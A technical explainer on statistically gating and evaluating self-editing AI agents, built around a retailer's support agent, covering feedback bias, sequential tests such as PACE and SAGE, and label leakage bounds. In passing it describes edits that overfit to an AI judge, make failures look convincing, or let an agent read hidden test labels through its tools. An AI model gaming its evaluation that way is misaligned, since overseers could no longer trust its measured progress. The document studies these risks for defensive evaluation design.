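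Whether feedback from real use counts as a gold label depends on who gives it and what they know. A customer who says the agent cancelled the wrong order is the best authority on which order she meant, but she isn't an authority on the refund policy. A supervisor who checks the conversation against the policy provides a gold label, even if the company calls it a routine review. Collecting labels this way may cost less than commissioning a test set, because the work is already part of somebody's job, but the evaluation still relies on gold labels.

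Tablan and colleagues note that feedback in a real deployment arrives late, goes missing or is wrong, but they don't study these problems, each of which would affect a nightly loop differently.

Late feedback is the easiest to handle. A customer may not learn that her order was wrongly cancelled until her parcel fails to arrive four days later, and by then the retailer may have changed the agent's instructions four times. If the system records which version was used in each conversation, it can still link the complaint to the right one. But the updates made in the meantime will not have taken the complaint into account, and some may have built on the mistake.

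Missing feedback can distort a comparison even if everyone who responds is honest. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 900 of 1,000 conversations correctly. If 5% of the well-served customers and 30% of the badly served ones leave a rating, the retailer gets 45 good ratings and 30 bad ones, so 60% are good. A new instruction to ask for a rating after every friendly conversation might double the response rate among well-served customers, giving 90 good ratings and 30 bad ones. The share of good ratings would then rise to 75%, even though the service had not improved.

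The bias toward pleasing the user is worse because it can reward the wrong rule. Agreement between runs couldn't distinguish the true 30-day refund deadline from a false 60-day one. Customer ratings would favour the false one, because a customer who asks for a refund on day 40 would get it under the 60-day rule. More ratings would only make that preference clearer. The retailer would need evidence from its own side of the transaction, such as the refund policy or a later check by the accounts team.

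### Comparing versions on real customers

The retailer could avoid some of these problems with an A/B test, running both versions at once and assigning each new customer at random to the incumbent or the candidate. Both versions would then face the same mix of requests and the same delays. The retailer could compare them on something it already records, such as how many customers write again within a week, so nobody would have to label individual conversations.

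Random assignment removes differences between the two groups of customers, but it can't fix a poor measure. A candidate agent could reduce repeat contacts by solving more problems, by granting every refund, or by making customers give up. In all three cases, the A/B test would correctly show that the candidate reduced repeat contacts.

A live test also takes time. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 16p(1 − p)/δ² conversations per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of δ in a success rate near p. If p is 90%, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 14,400 conversations with each version, or two weeks for a shop with 2,000 conversations a day. The same shop could detect a change of five points in little more than half a day, though it would have to wait another week if the measure is repeat contacts.

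Nightly edits usually make small differences, so a live test in this loop is better for catching serious failures than for confirming each gain. The test would also expose half of the customers to a version that nobody has shown to be safe, and restoring the previous version wouldn't undo mistakes such as sending a parcel to the wrong address.

### When an update changes its own test

A live comparison at least includes customers who can respond to the agent. Customers in recorded conversations can't, so a test on recordings may give the opposite result from a live one. Suppose a new instruction offers a small credit to anyone who complains about a late parcel. It looks like an improvement when tested on last week's conversations, but once it goes live, customers learn that complaining earns a credit, and many more of them complain.

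Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, include this response in the definition of an improvement. Let J(a; W) be the performance of agent a in world W. Let W₀ be the world with the incumbent deployed, and W₁ the world that results from deploying the candidate. The true gain is

Δ* = J(candidate; W₁) − J(incumbent; W₀).

It has two parts:

Δ* = [J(candidate; W₀) − J(incumbent; W₀)] + [J(candidate; W₁) − J(candidate; W₀)].

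The true gain is the sum of the gain if everyone kept behaving as before and the effect of people changing their behavior in response to deployment. If the credit improves performance on existing requests by 3 points but the extra complaints lower it by 5, the true gain is −2 points.

An evaluation has "improvement fidelity" if the gains it estimates keep their sign and order after deployment. The term covers only the updates that the loop actually proposes. This creates a second problem, operator shift, in which a scorer that was accurate on the updates the retailer used to check it may be inaccurate on those the proposer now writes.

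High average accuracy doesn't rule this out. Imagine 100 versions of an agent, with true scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1. A scorer rates 98 of them perfectly and swaps the scores of the other two, which are neighbours. Its average error is only about 0.0002, but if the proposer keeps suggesting the worse of those two as a replacement for the better one, the gate will make the wrong decision every time.

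Small errors in the estimated gains matter less if the candidates are far apart. If every estimate is within ε of the true gain, the chosen candidate can fall short of the best by at most 2ε. If the best candidate leads the next by more than 2ε, the gate will pick it.

The researchers tested these ideas in simulations. Across 90 decisions in two small poker games and a multi-agent environment, the option that an easy-to-compute score ranked first was not among the best after deployment in 51 cases. A separate experiment with Leduc poker varied how far the opponents could adapt. The share of apparent improvements that made the player worse rose from 2.5% after one step of adaptation to 51.7% after eight. These opponents were trying to win, so the figures probably overstate how strongly a shop's customers would respond.

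### Choosing which updates to test thoroughly

A more realistic test can reveal such reversals, but it may take too many resources to run on every candidate. The researchers' method, PIVOT-KG, starts with scores from a less demanding test and corrects them using past cases where results from both tests were available. It then runs the realistic test on the candidate whose result should most improve the final choice, relative to the resources needed. Testing isn't worthwhile for a candidate that is almost certainly bad or one that would win whatever the result.

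The table reports "regret", the true gain of the best option minus the true gain of the chosen option. Keeping the incumbent counts as an option. The comparison method runs the same number of realistic tests without targeting them.

| Simulation | Realistic tests | Regret, untargeted | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv driving | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |
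| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |

Targeting clearly helped in the driving simulation and Leduc poker. It made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and the Melting Pot result is too uncertain to interpret. The driving result came from a redesigned experiment with eight candidates, after two earlier versions had shown no clear difference at their main test budgets. Results from a second driving simulator were also unclear. Wang and colleagues conclude that targeting helps when a test can change the decision and is precise enough to settle it.

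A live comparison would be expensive for the retailer, and PIVOT-KG's approach would help it choose which of several promising edits to test on the next two weeks of traffic. But a test on 5% of customers might miss much of the deployment response, because word about the credits would spread only once most customers could get them.

To estimate the corrections, the retailer would also need a record of the nightly scores and live results of earlier edits. If it measured the live results with trusted outcomes, this record would be another calibration set.

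## How does chance mislead a gate that is used many times?

Even with perfect labels, the retailer couldn't safely keep every candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. A score comes from a limited number of conversations, and the agent doesn't handle the same request equally well every time. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent can therefore win by luck, and this is more likely to happen at least once when the gate runs every night.

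Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of handling any test conversation correctly, and none of the next 50 edits changes that. The retailer runs each candidate on 100 conversations and grades every conversation correctly. The highest of the 50 scores will typically be 88% or 89%, eight or nine points above the candidate's true success rate. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest one probably belongs to a lucky candidate. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and *SAGE* applies the idea to agents that edit their own skills.

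Chance also misleads a nightly gate, even though it doesn't pick the best of 50. If the retailer reruns the incumbent beside each candidate and accepts any higher score, it will accept about 23 of these 50 worthless edits. More test conversations would only help the gate catch harmful edits. They wouldn't reduce the number of worthless edits accepted, because one of two equally good agents nearly always scores slightly higher.

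Suppose the gate accepts a candidate because of a lucky run. If it stores that score instead of rerunning the candidate as the new incumbent, later candidates must beat an inflated score. The gate may then reject a better candidate that has an ordinary run.

Reusing the same 100 conversations makes the problem worse. Some edits happen to suit those conversations, so they will do better on every rerun but not with next week's customers.

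### Counting wins and losses

A better gate estimates how easily luck could have produced a result. It runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores ties, because a task that both pass or both fail gives no reason to prefer either version. On each remaining task, a worthless edit is as likely to win as to lose.

Suppose the candidate wins 10 tasks, loses 2 and ties the rest. If the edit is worthless, each of the 12 untied tasks is like a toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely outcomes, and 66 + 12 + 1 = 79 of them contain at least ten heads, so the chance that a worthless edit does this well is 79/4096, or about 0.019. This is a one-sided sign test, and most researchers would call the result significant for a single candidate.

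But the retailer has a new candidate every night. If it tests 50 worthless candidates at that level, it will accept about one on average, and it has a 62% chance of accepting at least one.

The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error among the tests. Keeping the chance of any false accept below 5% over 50 tests requires each candidate to pass at the 0.001 level. With 12 deciding tasks, a candidate would have to win all 12, because the probability of winning at least 11 by chance is 0.003. The retailer would also have to know the number of tests in advance, which it can't in a loop with no planned end.

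### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong

The sign test also assumes that the retailer decides how many tasks to run before it sees any results. If it checks after every conversation and stops at the first significant result, each check is another chance for a significant result to arise by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a gate that allows such checks without raising the error rate.

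PACE treats the comparison as a betting game. The gate starts with an imaginary stake E of 1 and bets half of it on the candidate at each deciding task. A win multiplies E by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. In general, with w = 1 for a win and w = 0 for a loss, the update is

E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)),

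and the gate accepts when E ≥ 1/α. The default settings are λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

For a worthless edit the bet is fair, since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The expected stake stays at 1 however long the game lasts, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds over the whole game, so the retailer can stop at any time.

Eight straight wins bring E to 25.6, enough to accept. Ten wins and two losses bring it to 14.4, so a candidate with that record passes only if the losses came late enough for E to reach 20 first. The sign test would accept the record in any order, but PACE is stricter because it allows stopping early.

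ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models solving school mathematics problems. A separate model proposed edits to the prompt, the gates reused 40 labelled tasks, and another 120 tasks were used only to measure the results. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it would be a large, genuine improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available and the agent's answers varied between runs.

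| Experiment | Model | Edits accepted per run, greedy | Share of those that were false | Edits accepted per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, greedy | Change in accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Planted improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| No large improvement | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
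| No large improvement | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| No large improvement | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

"False" here includes both harmful edits and edits that made no difference. When an improvement was planted, PACE accepted only that edit in all five runs. The accuracy figures are less certain than the number of accepted edits, and the 20-point gap for the 3B model could be due to chance.

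An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in these experiments. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from requiring strong paired evidence, while the betting game mainly reduces the number of evaluations. On the 1.5B model with the planted improvement, PACE scored 1,712 problems and the greedy gate scored 2,080.

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so a 5% limit still permits an average of 2.5 false accepts over 50 worthless candidates. The guarantee also assumes that a worthless candidate is no more likely to win than lose its next deciding task. This assumption may fail if the proposer has already fitted its edits to the reused tasks, and ZayxShawn offers only experimental evidence on this.

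### Making losses count for more

SAGE's gate uses a fixed set of tasks and can treat a loss as more serious than a win. If w is the number of wins, ℓ the number of losses and λ the weight of a loss (unrelated to the λ in PACE), the gate accepts an edit only if

- w − λℓ is positive
- the wins are too numerous to put down to luck
- the edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks the incumbent solved.

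Otherwise the gate abstains and keeps the incumbent. For the second condition, it calculates the probability of at least w wins in w + ℓ deciding tasks if each task has a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being a win. This is the sign test when λ is 1. If λ is 2, an edit must win two-thirds of the deciding tasks just to match that chance.

A greedy gate would accept all four records in the next table.

| Wins and losses | Luck probability, λ = 1 | Luck probability, λ = 2 | Final stake in PACE |
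|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 8 and 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 25.6 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.019 | 0.18 | 14.4 |

*SAGE* replaced only SkillOpt's gate, kept its proposer unchanged, and tested the change on five benchmarks with four models. Accepted edits broke a smaller share of already solved tasks in 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations, and the same share in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the share fell from 36.5% to 0% on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA.

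SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 combinations, averaging 8.7 points more than SkillOpt. On LiveMath with DeepSeek-V4, the score rose from 34.2 to 48.8. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.2 points of the average gain, and the test for luck added the other 2.5. The results don't include the starting skill's score, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from keeping good edits and how much from refusing bad ones.

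*SAGE* acknowledges that its error rate, like PACE's, applies only to a single comparison, because the loop reuses the validation tasks. Its settings were tuned on held-out labelled data.

### Separate limits for failed and successful tasks

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, set one requirement for the tasks the incumbent fails and another for the tasks it handles, which they call retained tasks. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Let L be the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in the overall average, and δ the most that performance on retained tasks may change on average, in either direction. If every change on the retained tasks turns out to be a loss, then

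overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

Suppose the support agent fails 10% of conversations and a new instruction fixes 40% of those, so L is 4 points. If performance on the other 90% changes by at most 3 points on average, that lowers the overall score by at most 2.7 points, so the overall gain is at least 1.3 points.

The "two-gate" rule sets these limits in advance. It accepts a candidate only if the estimated L is large enough, the estimated change on retained tasks is small enough, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after subtracting possible errors in the estimates. In the example, if the estimates of L, Z and the retained change could each be off by one point, the guarantee would fall to 3 − 0.91 × 4, or about −0.6 points, and the rule would reject the instruction.

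Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of accepted updates, and that the total chance of error stays within a limit. The retailer would need fresh reference data after each accepted update, because the old records describe the previous version's failures and also helped to select its successor.

The rule counts every permitted change as a loss, so it can't approve anything once the agent is close to perfect. With δ at 3 points, approvals stop at roughly 97%, or earlier if the estimates are imprecise. A second rule in the same paper subtracts only the losses it measures, so it can approve improvements above that level.

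### Trusting a whole sequence of updates

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out conditions under which a retailer could trust a year of updates as well as a single one.

The first is an error budget that accounts for the loop's history. Suppose the chance of accepting a bad candidate on night i is at most δᵢ, whatever happened on earlier nights. Then the chance of accepting at least one bad candidate during the run is at most the sum of the δᵢ. The nights needn't be independent, which matters because each proposal builds on earlier results. Every comparison uses up some of the budget, even if it ends in rejection.

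One way to meet each night's limit is to compare the two versions on m fresh tasks, chosen after the candidate is final. If each task gives a difference between −1 and 1, the gate accepts when

average difference > τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δᵢ)/m).

Here τ is the gain the retailer requires, b is an allowance for mismatch between the test and real deployment, and the last term allows for chance. With 16 tasks, no ties, a 5% limit and both τ and b at zero, a candidate must win at least 13 tasks. A worthless candidate would win that many only 1.1% of the time, so the formula is stricter than necessary.

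A hidden set reused every night doesn't count as fresh, because even its yes-or-no answers leak information. The guarantee needs fresh tasks, which means a lot of labelling. If the retailer spread a total 5% chance of error evenly over 365 nights, it would need about 7,100 new labelled conversations each night to bring the allowance for luck down to 5 points. A test that accounted for ties would need fewer, but probably still far more than one employee could label.

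Dividing the budget evenly also requires a known end date. If the loop has none, Lu suggests halving the share each night. Under a sign test with a 5% total budget, an edit with no losses would then need six wins on the first night and 35 on the thirtieth. Sengupta's gate for harness edits also gives each edit a shrinking share of one budget, and may go on rejecting edits indefinitely.

Gao and colleagues contrast PACE, which limits the error in a single round, with the Statistical Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that limits the chance of any false accept across rounds. Their own gate, TRUST, also controls errors across rounds and reached higher final scores than both in their experiments.

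### The same tests with a judge

The arithmetic doesn't require gold labels, because PACE uses only a series of wins and losses, which a judge can supply by choosing the better of two conversations. The retailer could then test each edit on thousands of conversations without paying anyone to label them, so chance would have little effect on the results.

Some reference-free gates would benefit from more protection against chance. GUARD's gate, for example, can accept an edit that improves three tasks and harms one, but a worthless edit would do at least that well by chance 31% of the time.

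With a judge, the tests establish only that the judge prefers the candidate. Suppose an edit makes the agent sound more confident without improving its work, and the judge prefers the new version in 70% of the conversations where it has a preference. After 20 such conversations, a typical record is 14 wins and 6 losses, and chance alone would produce a record at least that good with probability 0.06. After 100, a typical record is 70 wins and 30 losses, and the probability falls to 0.00004. PACE would typically accept the edit after about 40. The extra data correctly rules out luck, but it also makes the retailer more certain that the edit improved the agent's work, which is false.

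Lu gives an extreme case in which a biased measure always favours a candidate that is worse in deployment. The gate can reject that candidate only if the allowance b is large enough, and b has to come from evidence outside the test. For a judge, that evidence would normally be a calibration set.

Even a correct allowance may let few edits through the gate. With the four-option judge described earlier, a real gain of 5 points would appear as about 2.5, and an edit that only made failures more convincing could appear to gain 3 points. An allowance of 3 points would block both edits.

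Cai and colleagues show that if a score is never wrong by more than ε on any output, a gain of γ in that score guarantees a real gain of at least γ − 2ε. If a judge passes even one completely failed conversation, its error on that conversation is 1, so ε is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any real gain.

### The improvements a strict gate rejects

A gate that requires strong evidence also rejects real improvements, especially small ones. Under a sign test at the 5% level, an edit needs at least five wins even if it has no losses, so an instruction that fixes four rare but serious failures would not pass.

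More tasks help, but detecting a small gain can take thousands. Suppose an edit fixes 3.5% of conversations and breaks 2.5%, a net gain of one percentage point. The retailer would need about 3,700 paired conversations for an 80% chance of accepting it. PACE's default bet is too large for this edit, which wins only 58% of the deciding tasks. PACE's stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of them, so it would probably never reach 20, however many conversations the retailer ran. A smaller bet would help, but it would slow decisions about large gains.

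ZayxShawn's results show a milder version of this drawback. When the planted improvement was about 18 points instead of 57, PACE gained 14 points on average. The greedy gate gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

Cai and colleagues found far more rejection on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming. Their gate required confidence bounds, not just estimates, to meet its targets on failed and retained tasks. It approved 2 of 288 proposed outputs, although between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each of three proposal methods appeared to meet the targets on separate audit tasks. Those audit estimates were noisy, and the target for retained tasks was too loose to guarantee an overall gain, so these percentages don't measure how many improvements the gate missed. But extra runs confirmed that one rejected candidate improved performance on the audit tasks by at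 least 5.6 points. In the original validation, its estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm. The support agent stays the same after a false reject, but a false accept may cause it to send customers the wrong parcels. The retailer could recover some of the small gains by testing a week's edits together, since a combined gain of seven points is easier to detect than seven separate gains of one point. It would still need to check the combined edits for regressions.

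## What makes a gold evaluation read-only, and what can it tell?

The retailer will eventually want to know whether the nightly edits have improved the agent, however strict its gate is. Measuring this requires gold labels, but the loop is still label-free as long as the resulting scores don't change what it does.

### Setting up the evaluation

Suppose the retailer plans to run its loop for 20 nights. Before the first night, it draws 500 conversations at random from the kind of requests it expects, records the correct outcome of each, and keeps them out of the loop's data. It also commits to stopping after 20 nights and shipping whichever version is the incumbent at that point.

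Every night, the retailer saves a complete copy of the agent, including its instructions, memory and tool definitions, and records exactly which model it runs on. To score a version, it runs a copy with learning switched off, so the agent can't save lessons from the test conversations. It also keeps the traces of those conversations away from the proposer. In their trading benchmark, Lin and colleagues likewise copy the agent's memories or skills at six points in each run and test the copy on tasks that never feed an update.

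The surest way to stop the results from influencing the loop is to produce them only after it has ended. The saved versions are mostly text files, so the retailer could score all 20 on one day. This fails if the model's provider has changed or withdrawn the model by then. To avoid that risk, the retailer would have to score each version on the night it was produced and keep the results from anyone who could act on them.

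*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes software with such a mode. In this mode, the software accepts every model a developer submits and emails the test result to a third-party address the developer can't access.

When the loop is over, the retailer reports the scores of all 20 versions. It should also score the candidates that the gate rejected, because otherwise it can't tell how many improvements the gate missed. (Chen and colleagues reversed the roles in their test of judges, where the gate used labels and the researchers only recorded the judge's scores.)

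### How labels leak back

| Leak | How it could happen at the support desk | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The retailer ends the loop on night 12 because the gold score has started to fall | Fix the number of nights in advance |
| Choosing a checkpoint | It ships the version from night 9, which scored highest | Fix the rule for choosing the final version in advance |
| Tuning the gate | It relaxes the judge's threshold after a week without gains | Set the gate with other data before the loop starts |
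| Rerunning | It restarts the loop after a bad result and reports only the second run | Report every run |
| Access through tools | The agent searches the order database and finds the employee's notes on a test conversation | Store the labels where the agent's tools can't reach them |

Most of these problems are much older than language-model agents. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) name tuning, stopping conditions and reporting only the best model as ways researchers overfit to a holdout set, the data they set aside for testing.

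Zhang and colleagues prevented several of these leaks in GUARD. They stripped answers from the loop's data, turned off its optional early stopping in every reported run, and froze the harness before testing it. However, they reported the best of five configurations on the calendar tools, which is a leak of the second kind, and they disclosed that they had done so.

Leaks from rerunning are the hardest to prevent because they happen between runs. Even if every run follows the protocol, a researcher who abandons one method after a poor test score and publishes the next has used the gold labels to choose a method. A public benchmark that a whole field reuses has the same weakness.

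### Putting a number on the leakage

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value by chance. For n independent scores between 0 and 1,

Pr(|average − true value| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 500 tasks and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05. Solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 500)) = √(3.689/1000) ≈ 0.061.

If the retailer tests a single version that it chose in advance, the measured score is within 6.1 points of the true score, with 95% confidence.

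With 20 versions, there are 20 chances of a misleading score. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate goes wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. The retailer can therefore allow each version an error probability of 0.05/20, which gives

ε = √(ln(2 × 20/0.05)/1000) ≈ 0.082.

All 20 scores are then simultaneously within 8.2 points of their true values. This holds even if the versions depend on one another and on everything else in the loop, as long as nothing in the loop came from the 500 labels.

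Now suppose the retailer uses the labels to accept or reject each night's candidate, and the loop receives that one-bit answer. The second night's candidate may depend on the first answer, so it could be either of two versions. The third night's could be any of four, and the twentieth night's any of 2¹⁹. Including the starting version, 2²⁰ versions could arise, or about a million.

The loop meets only a few of them, but the labels determine which ones. The retailer therefore needs a bound that covers every version the loop could have reached:

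ε = √((ln(2/0.05) + 20 ln 2)/1000) ≈ 0.132.

In general, if M versions could arise, ε = √(ln(2M/0.05)/(2n)). The table applies this formula to several kinds of feedback, always with 500 tasks.

| What the loop learns from the labels | Possible versions, M | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the retailer tests one version | 1 | 6.1 points |
| Nothing, and the retailer tests 20 versions | 20 | 8.2 |
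| Accept or reject for up to 20 rounds, with new tasks after the first acceptance | 20 | 8.2 |
| Accept or reject for up to 20 rounds, with new tasks after the third acceptance | 1,350 | 10.4 |
| Accept or reject for 20 rounds, with the same tasks throughout | About 1 million | 13.2 |
| The exact score for 20 rounds | About 10⁵¹ | 35 |
| Accept or reject for 365 rounds, with the same tasks throughout | About 10¹¹⁰ | 51 |

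Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If everything earlier steps revealed about the data fits in k bits, the chance of a misleading result rises by at most a factor of 2ᵏ. Renggli and colleagues use the same count for their accept-or-reject tests.

The calculation has several assumptions:

- The 500 tasks are independent draws from the population the retailer cares about. If they came from only 50 customers, they would carry less information.
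- The agent's result on one test task doesn't affect its result on the next.
- Nobody passes any other information about the labels to the loop.
- Any random choices by the proposer are independent of the labels.

The bounds are also conservative. For an agent with a success rate near 80%, an ordinary 95% interval for one fixed version would be about 3.5 points either way, compared with 6.1 from Hoeffding's inequality. A bound of 13.2 points means that overfitting could explain an error of that size, not that the loop will overfit by that much.

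Machine-learning competitions suggest that the amount of overfitting from repeated scoring can vary widely. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied public leaderboards, where participants submit predictions, see their scores and try again. They found little overfitting in the real submissions they examined from one Kaggle competition. But when they deliberately attacked a standard leaderboard, its accuracy fell rapidly as submissions increased. An agent that edits its own instructions isn't attacking the test, but it may make many more attempts than a human competitor. In the Atari experiments, most agents did worse when the audit revealed its scores after a rejection.

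### Reusing a hidden test set

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.05 a participant can see at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions they make.

After k submissions on n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3). The usual leaderboard's error can grow with √k. No leaderboard can get its error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

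This protection applies to each participant separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. A retailer that ran separate loops for refunds, deliveries and returns against the same hidden conversations would have a similar problem.

In the table of bounds, replacing the tasks after the first acceptance has a similar effect. Until then the loop has received only rejections, which is just one possible sequence of feedback. The feedback therefore doesn't increase the number of possible versions, and the bound stays at 8.2 points. Renggli and colleagues offer this as a third mode of their software, between full feedback and none.

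Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on training data with its score on the hidden set. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget reaches zero. The method can check a huge number of models as long as few of them overfit. A reference-free loop can't use it directly because it has no labelled training data.

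Renggli and colleagues calculate that a much stricter test, which measures accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence, would need about 46,000 labels for one model, 63,000 for 32 models without feedback, and 157,000 for 32 models with accept-or-reject feedback. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, assuming each label takes two seconds. If marking a support conversation takes three minutes, 500 conversations would take 25 hours and 46,000 would take 2,300 hours.

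The old labels are still useful after too much information about them has leaked into the loop. Once a test set has been used for its planned number of evaluations, Renggli and colleagues' software prompts developers for a new one, and they can use the old one as ordinary validation data.

### What to measure besides the final score

The final score alone can't show whether the edits caused an improvement, so Lin and colleagues also compare the updated agent with one that works through the same tasks but never updates itself. They also rerun the updated agent with its learned material removed. If the material helps, removing it should lower the score.

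They tested each agent on new tasks similar to those it had learned from, and on "transfer" tasks that also changed how the market information appeared or who the opponents were. The table gives differences in the benchmark's own score, not in percentage points.

| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on transfer tasks | Effect of the learned material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
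| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.01 |

SkillBoost, from the same team as the benchmark, is the most convincing. It improved on both kinds of task, and removing its skill document eliminated the improvement. SkillOpt improved on similar tasks, but removing its document made almost no difference overall, so its gain is hard to attribute to what it learned.

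The two comparisons also give a rough idea of the noise. The model's weights never change, so an agent with its skill document removed should do about as well as one that never had a document. But if the two kinds of task count equally, SkillOpt's average gain was about 0.25 and the effect of its document was −0.03, so the two controls differed by nearly 0.3. With a gap that large, SkillOpt's loss of 0.27 on transfer tasks looks uncertain too.

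The retailer should record which conversations each version gets right so it can find regressions on individual tasks, but some apparent regressions will be due to chance. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of handling each of the 500 test conversations correctly. If the retailer runs the same version twice, about 80 conversations will pass the first time and fail the second (0.8 × 0.2 × 500). Running each version several times reduces this noise and needs no extra labels, because the correct outcomes are already on record.

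Lin and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested whether agents kept a skill while learning unrelated ones. The agent that never updated scored lower on the second test in 23.6% of cases, although it had learned nothing that could displace the skill. SkillOpt scored lower in 20.8% of cases, but its average loss in those cases was 5.6, compared with 3.1 for the agent that never updated. Counting only how often scores fell would have made SkillOpt look safer.

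**Peak-to-final loss** is the best score during the run minus the final score. It shows whether a loop found a good version and then lost it, as happened in several of the Atari runs. But luck inflates the best score. If the true score of the retailer's agent stayed at 80% throughout, the highest of its 20 measured scores would still be about three points above its typical final score. Lin and colleagues avoid this bias by comparing two checkpoints fixed in advance, one before the unrelated learning and one after it.

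A gold evaluation can show whether the gap between the loop's score and the gold score is growing. If the judge's approval rises from 84% to 91% over 20 nights while the gold score stays at 80%, the edits have probably overfit to the judge. A constant gap matters less, because it needn't affect how the agent's versions rank.

The retailer can make the same comparison for individual decisions if it has scored the rejected candidates. Lin and colleagues did this with an open acceptance rule and with one whose safeguards required an improvement and limited regressions.

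| Measure | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the loop's tests and the held-out tests | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that improved held-out performance | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better candidates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, but they didn't make the loop's tests any better at predicting held-out performance. They worked mainly by making the loop accept fewer updates, which a final score would not have shown.

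**Adapting to a changed rule.** In a third kind of run, Lin and colleagues reversed the rule the agent had learned and then gave it two examples of the new one. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no method adapted significantly better than the agent that never updated. At the support desk, the equivalent would be a refund deadline that moves from 30 days to 14. The retailer would have to revise its gold labels too, or an agent would lose points for following the new policy.

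All of these results come from short simulated trading tasks, so the measures may carry over to customer service better than the rankings do.

### Getting more from a few labels

The 500 test conversations are efficient because the retailer can replay them with every version of the agent and check the result against the recorded outcome. Real conversations happen only once, so somebody has to mark the agent's actual replies to find out how well it served last month's customers. The retailer has the resources to mark only a few.

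Prediction-powered inference combines those few marks with a judge's verdicts on many other conversations. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, a study of evaluation metrics, gives the estimate in a form that amounts to

λ × (average judge score on unmarked conversations) + average of (gold label − λ × judge score) on marked ones.

λ sets how much weight the judge gets. At 0, the judge has no effect on the estimate. At 1, the estimate is the judge's average, corrected by its average error on the marked conversations. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

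Suppose the judge approves 88% of 10,000 unmarked conversations. The experienced employee marks another 200, chosen at random, and finds that the agent handled 154 of them correctly, or 77%. The judge approved 172 of the same 200, or 86%, so its approval rate is 9 points too high. With λ at 1, the estimate of the agent's success rate is 88 − 9 = 79%.

Using the judge narrows the interval. If the judge and the employee disagreed on 26 of the 200 conversations, the 95% interval is about 4.9 points either way, compared with 5.8 from the employee's marks alone. Reaching 4.9 points without the judge would take about 285 marks. Lowering λ to about 0.7 makes the estimate from 200 marks as precise as one from roughly 310 marks without the judge.

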